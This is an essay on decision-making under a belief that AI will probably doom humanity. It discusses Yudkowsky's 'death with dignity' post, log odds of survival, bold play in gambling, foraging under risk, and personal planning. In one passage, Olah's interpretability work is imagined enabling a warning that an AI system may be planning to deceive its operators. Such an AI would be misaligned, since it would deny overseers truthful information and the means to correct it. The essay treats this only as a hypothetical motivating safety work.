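# Should the goal change when the world is probably doomed, or only the strategy?

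## What is being asked, and how did the question arise?

Some people try to do the most good they can in expectation, which means weighing the value of each possible result of an act by its probability. Some of them now think that humanity will probably not survive the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose such a person puts the chance of survival at 0.1%. Extraordinary work that doubled the chance would raise it to 0.2%, and humanity would still almost certainly not survive. Should that person keep aiming at survival, or aim at something within reach, such as improving the odds slightly or failing well?

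Calling the world "probably doomed" here means giving a good future a low probability. One answer is that people who believe this should keep their goal and change only their plans. Others hold that they do better to adopt a goal they can meet. Critics reply that this redefines success and amounts to self-deception. The best-known round of the dispute began on 1 April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed on the forum LessWrong that people should try to help humanity "die with dignity". He had by then written about the dangers of AI for some two decades. People disagreed about his proposal partly because they used "goal" and "success" in several senses.

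### Values, beliefs and plans

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Philosophers usually speak of expected utility, which Briggs (2014) defines in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* as an average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

Suppose an engineer is in a village of a hundred people below a failing dam. She wants to maximize the expected number of survivors, and she has time for one of two jobs. She can shore up the dam, which saves everybody if it holds and nobody if it gives way, or she can ferry people out by boat, which will certainly save thirty. In the morning she thinks a reinforced dam would have an 80% chance of holding, so shoring it up would save an expected 0.8 × 100 = 80 lives, against 30 for the boats. At noon she finds a new crack and lowers her estimate to 10%.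 Shoring up the dam would now save an expected 10 lives, and the boats would still save 30, so she should switch to the boats.

Her value function (also called a utility function) is the rule she used to score how good each outcome would be, regardless of how likely it was. It stayed the same all day, at one point per life. The crack changed her strategy, which is the plan she chose based on that rule and her beliefs.

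Her victory condition and her working target might also have changed, though the arithmetic does not require it. Her victory condition is what has to happen for her to count the effort as a success. In the morning that was presumably everyone in the village surviving. By evening she might count thirty survivors as a success, or she might call the day a defeat in which she did the right thing. The boats are the better choice either way. Her working target is what she aims at from hour to hour as a stand-in for the final goal, such as the number of boats launched before dark. That target serves her well as long as more boats mean more people out of the valley, but not if she starts sending boats off half empty to raise the count.

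The separation between values and probabilities goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered an agent who ranks lotteries, that is, packages of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They asked four things of the ranking:

- the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- the comparisons do not run in circles;
- no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it always decides the matter;
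- mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

If a ranking meets these conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. An outcome's utility is the same in every lottery, so survival has the same utility at one chance in a thousand as at one chance in two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel. Later theorists, most notably Leonard Savage, extended the approach to personal degrees of belief, which are the only probabilities anyone has for the end of the world.

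The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes the current form of the theory as having two functions, one that assigns numbers to consequences and one that gives probabilities. Bad news changes only the probabilities. For a person who reasons this way, learning that survival is unlikely can change which act is best, but it gives no reason to value survival less or a well-conducted failure more.

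This result is weaker than it may look. Expected utility theory describes how an agent's attitudes should fit together at a given time. It does not address which desires are appropriate, a limit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* makes explicit. Someone who valued only survival last year and values a dignified end this year may be coherent in both years. The theory allows this change and shows only that it needs some justification other than the odds.

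### Odds and log odds

The engineer could fall back on a lesser success, the boats. People who worry about extinction mostly think in terms of two outcomes, survival and the loss of everyone. With only two outcomes, expected value depends on the probability of survival, so the best act is the one that raises that probability most. Even a small increase can be worth a lot. In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians cut the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is a gain of the same size.

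Such a step is still hard to see, and hard to care about, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Log odds express the same chance on a different scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, a chance *p* has log odds of log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)) bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

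| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.20% | 0.10 |

Every row gains one bit, but the gain in probability is about 167 times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. The graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, steep around 50% and almost flat at both ends. When the probability is near zero, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability.

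### The post of April 2022

Yudkowsky helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. He used the idea before he made it a slogan. In a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published that November, someone asked him how he would redeploy the field's researchers. He said he did not know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, and thought people could at best prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant some fact that proved his model of the situation wrong in a favourable way. Preparing for an unknown miracle, he said, probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he expected. He reasoned that people who conduct themselves well on that course are better placed to use a miracle if one comes.

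Yudkowsky opens his post of the following April by claiming that humanity will not solve alignment or even try very hard to. When survival is this unlikely, he writes, it may be hard to feel motivated, "since doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%" (both figures are rounded). He therefore suggests reframing the problem, "especially on an emotional level", as helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would.

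Yudkowsky gives examples of failures that he considers more or less dignified. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, might at best enable someone at an AI company to warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators, and the managers might then carry on anyway. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without one, and more dignified to have tried for a warning and failed than never to have tried. He says of MIRI's own unsuccessful research that it would have been sadder to reach the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

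Yudkowsky then measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity. Such gains became commonly known as "dignity points". Under this definition, pursuing dignity still means trying to improve the odds of survival. When an imagined questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky asks how that would raise the log odds of survival. He adds, "My utility function isn't up for grabs, either," and says that if he regrets the death of his planet then he regrets it, and that pretending otherwise would be beneath his dignity.

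He does allow effort to change. He says that he fought hardest, to the point of partly burning himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was nearer 50% and the curve was steep, and that he now tries a little less hard. This is an ordinary adjustment of strategy for an agent with a fixed value function, since the same work raised the chance of survival more then than it does now.

The post's April Fool's Day date caused confusion. In the last exchange, a questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and the answer is "Why, of course!", followed by broad hints that it is not. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, had read and endorsed. According to Bensinger, the jokes were that last answer and the title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He said the rest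 gave Yudkowsky's honest view, together with a frame of mind that Yudkowsky had found relatively motivating and was recommending to others who shared his pessimism. Bensinger pointed out that neither believing in a high probability of doom nor adopting a mental framing device is a strategy.

He also addressed what the title might imply about MIRI. He said that much of its research leadership thought the chance of success very low, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and would not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and that not all of them put the chance of success below 5%. For the last point he cited a survey he had run a year earlier, in which five MIRI researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to tell much about an organisation, but three of them are much less pessimistic than the post.

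People who took the danger seriously soon objected. Jeffrey Ladish kept the strategy but rejected the name in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought that motivating oneself with dignity points was a form of self-deception.

### Estimates of doom in 2026

The post's premise is more pessimistic than most estimates of the probability of doom, or P(doom), circulating four years later. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists such estimates, beginning with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Elon Musk puts the probability at about 20%, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

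Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is closer to Yudkowsky than most. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, though he claims no precision. Alex Turner, the critic of 2022, puts the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it at more than 10%. The economist Tim Harford discusses Hubinger's remark in a sceptical column, *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

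These numbers are not directly comparable. Some cover ten years and others have no time limit, and "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Still, by their own figures, most of these people do not think the world is probably doomed, and Irving is a borderline case.

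The question is therefore what someone should aim at if they believe survival is unlikely. One can work on it without deciding whether Yampolskiy or LeCun is closer to the truth.

### Three readings of "dying with dignity"

Yudkowsky's proposal can mean at least three things, and the case for or against it depends heavily on which.

It may be only **a new measure**. The aim is still survival, and log odds are a convenient scale for recording progress towards it, much as decibels are convenient for recording very faint sounds. His definition of the unit supports this. Log odds always rise when the chance of survival rises, so if two acts lead to two known probabilities, the same act ranks higher on both scales.

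It may instead be **a new working target**. A person still values survival but aims from day to day to raise its log odds, because they can achieve that and take satisfaction in it. The phrase about the emotional level suggests this reading, as does Yudkowsky's advice against investing all one's emotion in a reward one will probably not get. Bensinger's paraphrase is also close to it, since he describes improving the chance step by step without becoming attached to the idea that the steps will add up to a high one.

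Or it may be **a new final end**, something valued for its own sake. On this reading, fighting extinction well is valuable even if the fight never had a chance. Yudkowsky's remarks about how humanity will look on its tombstone, and about taking pride in a species that at least knew what was coming, are hard to understand otherwise. He also tells the reader that whoever earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred points of their own. Those hundred points are a score for the person, since they cannot be log odds of survival.

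Some readers have taken the proposal as an outright change of goal. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary on LessWrong, observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing at all, and lists three remedies. They can change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can change their beliefs, which the writer calls hope. Or they can change their goal from humanity's survival to raising the log odds of it, which the writer takes to be Yudkowsky's proposal. The two easier remedies are risky because the best policy may differ after the change. The writer thinks Yudkowsky prefers changing the goal because a false belief affects everything one infers from it, whereas the substitute goal stays fairly close to the original.

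The summary does not distinguish a goal that stands in for survival from one that replaces it. Suppose a research group has one year left. It can spend the year on a tedious technical repair that nobody will ever hear of, which would raise the chance of survival from 0.10% to 0.11%, or on composing a magnificent public warning that everyone will ignore, which would leave the chance at 0.10%. If log odds are only a measure, the group does the repair and gains about 0.14 bits. If log odds are a working target, it also does the repair, although a group that had slipped into counting warnings might pick the wrong project, and would have reason to correct itself once it noticed. If dignity had become a final end, the group could choose the warning, knowing exactly how much chance of survival it was giving up, and would have made no mistake by its own standards.

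## If the goal stays fixed, what should change when success becomes unlikely?

The research group that picks the dull repair over the magnificent warning does so because it still wants survival. But as the outlook worsens, a person whose values have not changed may have reason to gamble more, work less hard, or spend what they would otherwise have saved. Whether they have such a reason depends, in each case, on more than the chance of success.

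### Taking bigger risks

In a book about how to gamble, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage consider a gambler who needs a certain sum of money and for whom anything less is worthless. She can bet any part of her money as often as she likes, and each bet either wins her an amount equal to her stake or loses the stake. Her chance of winning is the same every time. She stops when she reaches the sum or runs out of money. They ask how much she should stake on each bet.

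Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after the book, compares two ways of playing. In timid play, the gambler bets the same small amount each time. In bold play, she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

Suppose a gambler starts with a quarter of her target and plays boldly, betting everything she has. If she wins, she has half the target and bets all of it again. A second win gets her to the target, but a loss on either bet leaves her with nothing. Her chance of success is therefore *p*², where *p* is the chance of winning each bet. If *p* is 40%, her chance of success is 16%.

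If she bets equal stakes, starts with *x* of them, needs *a*, and loses each bet with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, she succeeds with probability ((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1), provided *p* is not one half. If each stake is 1% of the target, *x* = 25 and *a* = 100. At *p* = 40%, *q*/*p* is 1.5 and her chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

| How she bets, starting with a quarter of the target | 40% chance per bet | 50% chance per bet | 60% chance per bet |
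|---|---|---|---|
| Boldly | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| 25% of the target each time | 12.3% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5% of the target each time | 0.2% | 25% | 86.9% |
| 1% of the target each time | about 6 in 100 trillion | 25% | 99.996% |

The order reverses between the left column and the right, and in a fair game the size of the stake makes no difference. The reason is how much money she stakes in total. At 40%, she loses an average of 20 cents on every dollar she stakes. The bold gambler stakes a quarter of the target and then, with probability 0.4, half of it, for an expected total of 0.45 of the target. She loses 0.09 of the target on average, which leaves 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and this is her chance of success. The timid gambler makes 125 bets on average and stakes 1.25 times the target in total, so on average she loses nearly everything she brought. At 60%, each dollar staked earns an average of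 20 cents instead, so the bold gambler does worse because she stops betting too soon.

Dubins and Savage proved that when the bets are unfavourable, no strategy beats bold play. Siegrist shows that when the bets are favourable and there is a minimum stake, betting the minimum every time is best.

This result depends as much on the gambler's values as on the odds. If she valued every dollar equally, she should not bet at all with a 40% chance of winning each bet, since bold play turns her quarter of the target into an expected 16%. She gambles because anything short of the target is no use to her. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives is in the same position, because coming close to survival is worth nothing to them.

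Whether to be bold depends on whether ordinary play loses ground, not on whether failure is likely. Suppose a gambler has 90% of her target but wins only 40% of her bets. Bold play gives her an 81% chance of reaching it, while staking 1% of the target each time gives her under 2%, so she should be bold even though she will probably succeed. Now suppose she has only 1% of the target but wins 51% of her bets. Small stakes give her a 4% chance and bold play about 1%, so she should be patient even though she will probably fail. In a probably doomed world, the choice therefore depends on whether steady work is slowly improving the position or the position is getting worse every month.

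Siegrist points out that bold play is only one of infinitely many optimal strategies, and some of the others allow smaller stakes. A gambler with three eighths of the target can stake all of it, or she can stake one eighth to try to reach half and then continue in the same way. If she has a 40% chance of winning each bet, she reaches the target 25.6% of the time with either strategy.

When the size of bets is limited, betting less than the maximum can be strictly better. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) discusses a gambler who has 49% of her target and may stake no more than 30% of the target at once. If she stakes the full 30% and loses, three wins in a row will bring her only to 98%. If she stakes 29% and loses, three wins in a row will bring her exactly to the target. When wins are rare enough, this difference makes the smaller bet better. Bold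 play can also fail to be optimal when the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has. Both conditions are common outside casinos, where people can rarely commit everything at once and a stronger position usually brings better chances.

People trying to avert a catastrophe do not know *p* either. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) gives betting strategies that come close to the optimum whatever the chance of winning is. This may be possible because, if very small bets are allowed, a gambler can make many of them while losing almost nothing, learn whether the odds favour her, and then play accordingly.

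An American football team that is far behind can improve its chance of winning by choosing a plan with a worse average result. A team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns, since each brings at most eight points. The defence will concede short passes, but these gain perhaps ten yards each and use up time, so a team that completed nearly all of them might score once or twice and still lose. Long passes usually fail, but nothing else gains ground fast enough. Suppose that short passes would leave the team 16 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and that long passes would leave it 22 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the results follow a bell curve, short passes win about 2% of the time and long passes about 7%.

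A coach whose team is far behind may still call short passes because he cares about the margin of defeat, and losing by 14 looks more respectable than losing by 30. Or he may rest his best players for the sake of the championship. After extinction there are no later chances to save players for, which is the best reason for applying the football argument to it. But the argument needs caution, because a long pass risks only the team's own result, while a desperate scheme to save the world can use up money, trust and political goodwill that other people's efforts need, and may endanger bystanders who never agreed to the gamble.

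Biologists have a version of the same argument, known as the energy-budget rule. A small bird in winter must build up enough reserves by dusk to survive the night. It can feed in two places that yield the same amount on average, one steadily and the other erratically. Stephens worked out in 1981 which it should choose, and Houston and Rosenström (2023) state the result in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*. If the bird starts with reserves *x*₀ and gains *g* an hour on average for *s* hours, it should choose the steady place when *x*₀ + *gs* is above the level it needs. It should choose the erratic place when *x*₀ + *gs* is below that level, because an average day's feeding would then leave it short and only a better than average day would let it survive.

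Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos*, tested the idea on four juncos, which are small North American sparrows. A junco in his aviary needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. In some experiments he withheld food for an hour and then supplied 120 seeds an hour, which was plenty. In others he withheld it for four hours and then supplied 60 an hour, which was far too few. Each bird spent 24 trials learning what two dishes offered, then chose freely between them 25 times. One dish always held the same number of seeds, such as three. The other held one of two amounts with the same average, such as none or six with equal probability. With plenty of food, the birds preferred the constant dish in 26 of 34 experiments. With too little, they preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20. When supply and need were about equal, they had no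 clear preference in 16 of 30.

Later results have been less tidy than these. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, noticed a flaw in the early experiments. To keep the birds' intake on schedule, Caraco made them wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable dish therefore also brought variable delays, which animals like for other reasons. Caraco and his colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the food supply. Yellow-eyed juncos then chose the variable option at 1°C, when they burn more energy, and the constant one at 19°C. But Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent between a safe and a risky lever, while hungry or thirsty mice avoided the risky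 one, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

The rule follows from arithmetic about thresholds, so it would hold even if no bird followed it, but the mixed experimental results are a reason to apply it carefully. Houston and Rosenström stress that low reserves alone do not make gambling right. It can be right only when the animal must reach a certain level by a certain time and the cautious option would fall short. Caraco reports a reviewer's suggestion that birds in a permanently poor place might do better to cut their needs and stay cautious than to keep gambling. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revision of the rule in which animals become indifferent to risk again when their prospects are very poor. This makes sense on Stephens's model, because a bird whose shortfall is far larger than luck could make up will almost certainly starve whichever place it picks.

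### Working harder where work counts

Effort also makes less difference when the prospects are very poor, and the size of the drop is easy to calculate. Write the log odds as *L* = ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance of survival and ln is the natural logarithm. If *p* rises by a small amount Δ*p*, then ln *p* rises by about Δ*p*/*p* and ln(1 − *p*) falls by about Δ*p*/(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

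Δ*L* ≈ Δ*p*/*p* + Δ*p*/(1 − *p*) = Δ*p* / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

and therefore Δ*p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ*L*. A small gain in log odds is worth *p*(1 − *p*) times as much in probability. (For log odds in bits, multiply by a further 0.69.)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so a small step in log-odds raises the chance of survival 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%. For a whole bit, which doubles the odds, the ratio is only 167 (16.7 percentage points against 0.1), because the factor changes over a step that large. The factor is just as small at 99.9% as at 0.1%, so work that adds a given number of bits also accomplishes little when survival is nearly certain.

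Yudkowsky decided to ease off for this reason. He argues that nobody can fight at full strength all the time, so people should work hardest when extra effort would most improve the chance of success.

The argument assumes that a day's work adds the same number of bits whatever the odds, which may not be true. Suppose survival depends on a chain of things that must all go right, and a project makes one of them 10% more likely than it was. The chance of survival then also rises by a tenth of its value, from 50% to 55% or from 0.1% to 0.11%. The project's value shrinks along with *p*, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Suppose instead that the project is a separate line of defence with a 1% chance of working by itself if everything else fails. At a 50% chance of survival it adds half a percentage point, because half the time nobody will need it. At 0.1% it adds almost a full point. Someone who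 can start such a project has more reason to work hard in a probably doomed world than in a hopeful one. The slope of the curve does not rule out such projects, though they may be rare, since whatever dooms the main effort could well doom the backup too.

Even where the assumption holds, a flatter slope doesn't by itself justify resting. By Gowers's arithmetic, a tenth of a percentage point of survival still amounts to more than eight million lives. For someone who cared only about survival, a flatter slope could never make a day at the beach better than a day of useful work, unless the rest helped them work later.

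Saving one's strength in case the curve gets steeper works less well than one might expect. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% today, good news would raise it to 30%, and a day of work adds a tenth of a bit to the log-odds of survival whenever it is done. For the 1% estimate to be consistent, the good news can have at most a 1-in-30 chance of arriving, since a thirtieth of 30% is already 1%. A day of work today raises the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. A day saved for the good news would raise it by about 1.5 points, but would be used at most one time in thirty, so it is worth about 0.05 points today, slightly less than working now. Waiting can still help if later work adds more bits per day, which it may well do, because the good news would probably show people what to work on.

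The remaining justification for easing off is that people value things besides survival, including their own lives while they last. Ruby (2025) takes this view in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a LessWrong post about living with the expectation of catastrophe. Ruby thinks people should work more and play less in the middle of the S-curve, and should not give up quite so much of the present at the bottom. Ruby also passes on Oliver Habryka's idea that a person can trade with the selves they would be in other possible worlds. They work harder in worlds where their work makes more difference, and in return they spend more time on hobbies in worlds where it makes less.

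The trade is sound as a policy adopted in advance. Suppose someone thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%. A day's work that raises the log odds of survival by a tenth of a bit adds about 1.7 percentage points if the chance is 50%, and 0.007 if it is 0.1%. If they plan to work a day more in the hopeful case and a day less in the bleak one, their average leisure stays the same and humanity's chance of survival improves. But someone who learns of the trade only after the bad news, and who would never have worked harder in better times, gets the extra leisure without having taken on the extra work. This objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who had already done his share.

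### Enjoying now or preparing for later

Much of what people do for the future is worthwhile only if someone survives to benefit from it. Suppose a person gives up something worth *C* now for a benefit worth *B* later. If *s* is the chance that the beneficiary survives until then, the sacrifice is worth making when *s* × *B* is greater than *C*. For example, giving up one good evening now for three later makes sense if the chance of living to have them is better than one in three.

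Ruby calls enjoying value now "harvesting" and preparing for future value "sowing". Ruby thinks most of the expected value lies in the future because the future could be so large. There are still reasons to harvest, since people need some rest and pleasure to work well, and the future may not come. People who never enjoy anything may also lose sight of what they are trying to save. In theory, doom shifts the balance towards harvesting, but Ruby thinks the right balance depends mostly on what a person needs to flourish, which varies from person to person. The post compares the situation to a fire that burns $999,000 of a million dollars in cash, after which nobody would throw in the remaining $1,000.

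All of this fits a fixed value function if the function included more than survival from the start. Ruby always valued good meals and time with family, and the bad news changed only how much of them to have now. A person who began to value such things because survival was out of reach would be changing their value function.

Saving for a pension and working to prevent the catastrophe are different kinds of sowing. A pension pays off only if the saver survives, and it doesn't make survival more likely, so its value falls in proportion to *s*. The value of prevention work need not do so, because it is the amount by which the work raises *s*, multiplied by the value of everything that depends on survival. Ruby makes a similar distinction in a footnote, saying that the tilt towards the present is strongest if nobody can do anything about the doom and weaker if people can still prevent it by acting.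 So a person could sensibly stop paying into a pension while still working sixty hours a week on AI safety.

Bad odds rarely justify cutting preparation to nothing, because the first bit of preparation is usually the most valuable. Imagine a person dividing 100 units of money between now and later, for whom each doubling of spending in either period is worth the same. If their chance of survival is *s*, the best plan is to save 100 × *s*/(1 + *s*) for later. That is 50 if survival is certain, about 33 at an even chance, and about 9 at a 10% chance. They save something even at low odds because surviving with no money would be so bad.

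*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives an example from one household. The writer, a former MIRI employee, expects disaster if AI companies soon set their systems to improving themselves, but plans for the minority of futures in which people survive. This is like carrying an umbrella on a hike when there is a 10% chance of rain, since the umbrella is useful if it rains even though it doesn't change the odds.

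In 2025 the writer and their spouse sold their shares in OpenAI, partly because of their view of the company, but mostly because the writer thinks that if the couple are still alive in 2040, the shares will probably have become worthless one way or another. An investment can have an excellent expected return and still be a poor buy for someone who will be dead in all the cases where it does well. The couple also grew two avocado trees from pits, although these take about a decade to bear fruit. A tree takes an afternoon or so to plant and could give fruit for many years, so it is worth planting even when *s* is small.

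The writer has also been playing a lot of video games. They told a puzzled reader that the value of doing things that help other people later, such as cleaning up a park, depends on how many people will be there to benefit, while the benefit of playing games is immediate. As survival becomes less likely, leisure therefore becomes more worthwhile compared with that kind of work and with saving. The writer has not given up on improving the odds of survival, and went to a protest against the AI race.

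Some people conclude that they should go much further than these modest adjustments, and spend their savings, borrow what they can and give up on having children. Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers AI very likely to destroy everything of value if it becomes powerful soon, argues against this in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, even for people whose estimate of doom is very high. His main point is that there are no good ways to trade a large part of a normal future for a much better present. Fulfilling a few long-held wishes early is sensible, but the benefits of going beyond that fall off quickly. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but becomes hollow long before a decade has passed.

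He applies this to savings, debt and children. He thinks people should keep saving, because money could also give them influence at a critical moment and they can withdraw it early if they have to. An American who empties a retirement account early pays a 10% penalty plus the tax due. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033, and intends to repay it if the world still exists, has to start setting money aside now and so gains very little from the loan. He thinks children's lives are worth having even if the world then ends, so the decision to have them does not depend on *s* the way a pension does.

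Two calculations support his caution. First, someone who puts the chance of doom within twenty years at 90%, with the same risk every year, still has a 56% chance of being alive in five years by their own estimate, and most bills come due well before the world would end. Second, suppose someone's reasoning leads them to a 1% chance of survival, but they allow a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case they would put survival at 80%. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 9%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. They should use that 9% for private decisions. Mowshowitz had watched people wreck their prospects over an earlier scare, which he thinks they had largely caught from one another.

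Mowshowitz's advice is weakest for people who have an unusually good use for money or time right now. If spending money today would improve the odds more than spending it later, the usual reasons for keeping a reserve are much weaker. He accepts this in principle but does not see many such opportunities.

### Do good plans look alike in doomed and hopeful worlds?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that good plans for a probably doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one, and that people overstate the difference. He based this on instrumental convergence, the observation that the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and acquiring skills, are useful for many different goals. He argued against going home to spend the last ten years with family and friends, because nobody would be left at work to use a lucky break. He would rather the field trained many new researchers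 even while it has no promising direction to give them, since one may turn up later and people will then need to be ready to pursue it.

His argument works well for skills and institutions that would be useful in many different futures. It is strongest when projects improve the odds by a fixed proportion. If one project would multiply the odds of survival by 1.2 and another by 1.1, whatever the current odds, the first is better at both 50% and 0.1%. Bad news might change how many hours a person spends on it, but not which project they should choose.

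The resemblance ends when projects work in different ways. Of the two described earlier, one makes a necessary link in the main plan 10% more likely, and the other adds a separate defence with a 1% chance of working. At a 50% chance of survival, the better link adds 5 percentage points and the separate defence adds 0.5. At a 0.1% chance, the better link adds 0.01 points and the separate defence adds nearly 1. As the main plan becomes less likely to succeed, people should put less work into improving it and more into starting others, if they can find any that would not fail for the same reasons.

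Turner's advice to build up strength also fails when ordinary progress loses ground. The advice amounts to making small, favourable bets, and it is good as long as the bets are favourable and there is time to make enough of them. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning each bet should bet small, but a gambler who wants the same sum and has only a 40% chance should bet big. Similarly, a football team that is 30 points down should throw passes that it would rightly avoid if it were ahead. It needs what Ladish's post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls "outs", the plays that could still win the game.

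The time left is easy to confuse with the odds of survival, because many pessimists also expect the end to come soon. Turner, for example, assumed ten years. Suppose that training a group of newcomers would add half a percentage point to the chance of survival if the world has five more years, and nothing otherwise, while the same effort spent on present research would add a tenth of a point immediately. Training is then the better choice whenever the chance of having five years is above one in five, whatever the overall chance of survival. It therefore makes sense for a pessimist who expects a slow decline over decades, but not for an optimist who expects everything to be settled within eighteen months.

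## Should one plan only for the worlds in which success is possible?

A football coach whose team is 30 points behind chooses his plays for the unlikely case in which his players catch many long passes.

Some people reason the same way about a world that is probably doomed. They think everyone will die unless some helpful assumption is true, such as that AI systems are easy to align, so they conclude that they may as well plan as though it is true. This is called conditioning on a favourable assumption.

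The case for it is a piece of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption is true. For any act,

chance of success = *p* × (chance if the assumption is true) + (1 − *p*) × (chance if it is false).

If nothing can succeed when the assumption is false, the second term is zero for every act. Each act's chance of success is then *p* times its chance in the favourable world. Multiplying every score by the same number cannot change their order, so the best act is the same whether *p* is one half or one in a million. A person can therefore choose by looking only at the worlds where the assumption is true, even while nearly certain that it is false.

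### Outs in a card game

When losing, players of the card game Magic: The Gathering routinely plan only for the ways they could still win. A 2015 strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, defines an "out" as a card or situation that has to turn up for a losing player to win. It advises the player to identify her outs and play as if one of them will come.

In the column's main example, only End Hostilities, a spell that clears the creatures off the table, can save the player. She can play normally, or she can prepare for the spell by keeping a creature in her hand, where the spell cannot reach it, and sacrificing another to protect her life total. If she does not draw the card, she loses either way. If she does draw it, she is likely to win if she prepared, but likely to lose if she played normally, because she will have too little life left. Preparing therefore has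 no downside, and she should do it whether her deck holds one copy of the card or four. With 40 cards left to draw from, her chance of finding it next turn is 2.5% with one copy and 10% with four.

The column also retells a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a damage spell that he could use on Ruel's best creature or on Ruel himself. Killing the creature would only have delayed his defeat by a few turns, though it looked sensible and one commentator wanted him to do it. Jones aimed at Ruel, then drew a second spell that dealt the last three points of damage. Aiming at Ruel would have been right even if the next card had been useless.

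By the same reasoning, a winning player should be pessimistic. If End Hostilities is the only card that can save her opponent, she should play as though he is about to draw it, because she wins anyway if he does not. Conditioning on an assumption is therefore a way of setting aside the games whose result the player cannot affect, rather than a form of hope.

### The goal stays and the plan changes

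Ladish applied the idea to extinction in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, after a colleague mentioned the Magic strategy in a discussion of Yudkowsky's post. He assumes that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, and disputes only the frame of mind that Yudkowsky recommends. A Magic player facing long odds knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to win until the game is over.

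Ladish gives the clearest statement of the view that the goal should stay the same and the strategy should change. Ladish's player keeps the same value function and still tries to win. Yudkowsky also keeps his value function, but he tells people to attach their emotions to something more attainable than victory.

The world is much more complicated than a card game, Ladish writes, and nobody can simply wait for a particular card, so playing to one's outs may mostly mean looking for some. People might search for alignment methods that could work, for exceptionally talented researchers, or for policies that would slow the race between AI developers and allow more time. He does not advise people to pick one clever scheme and hope it works.

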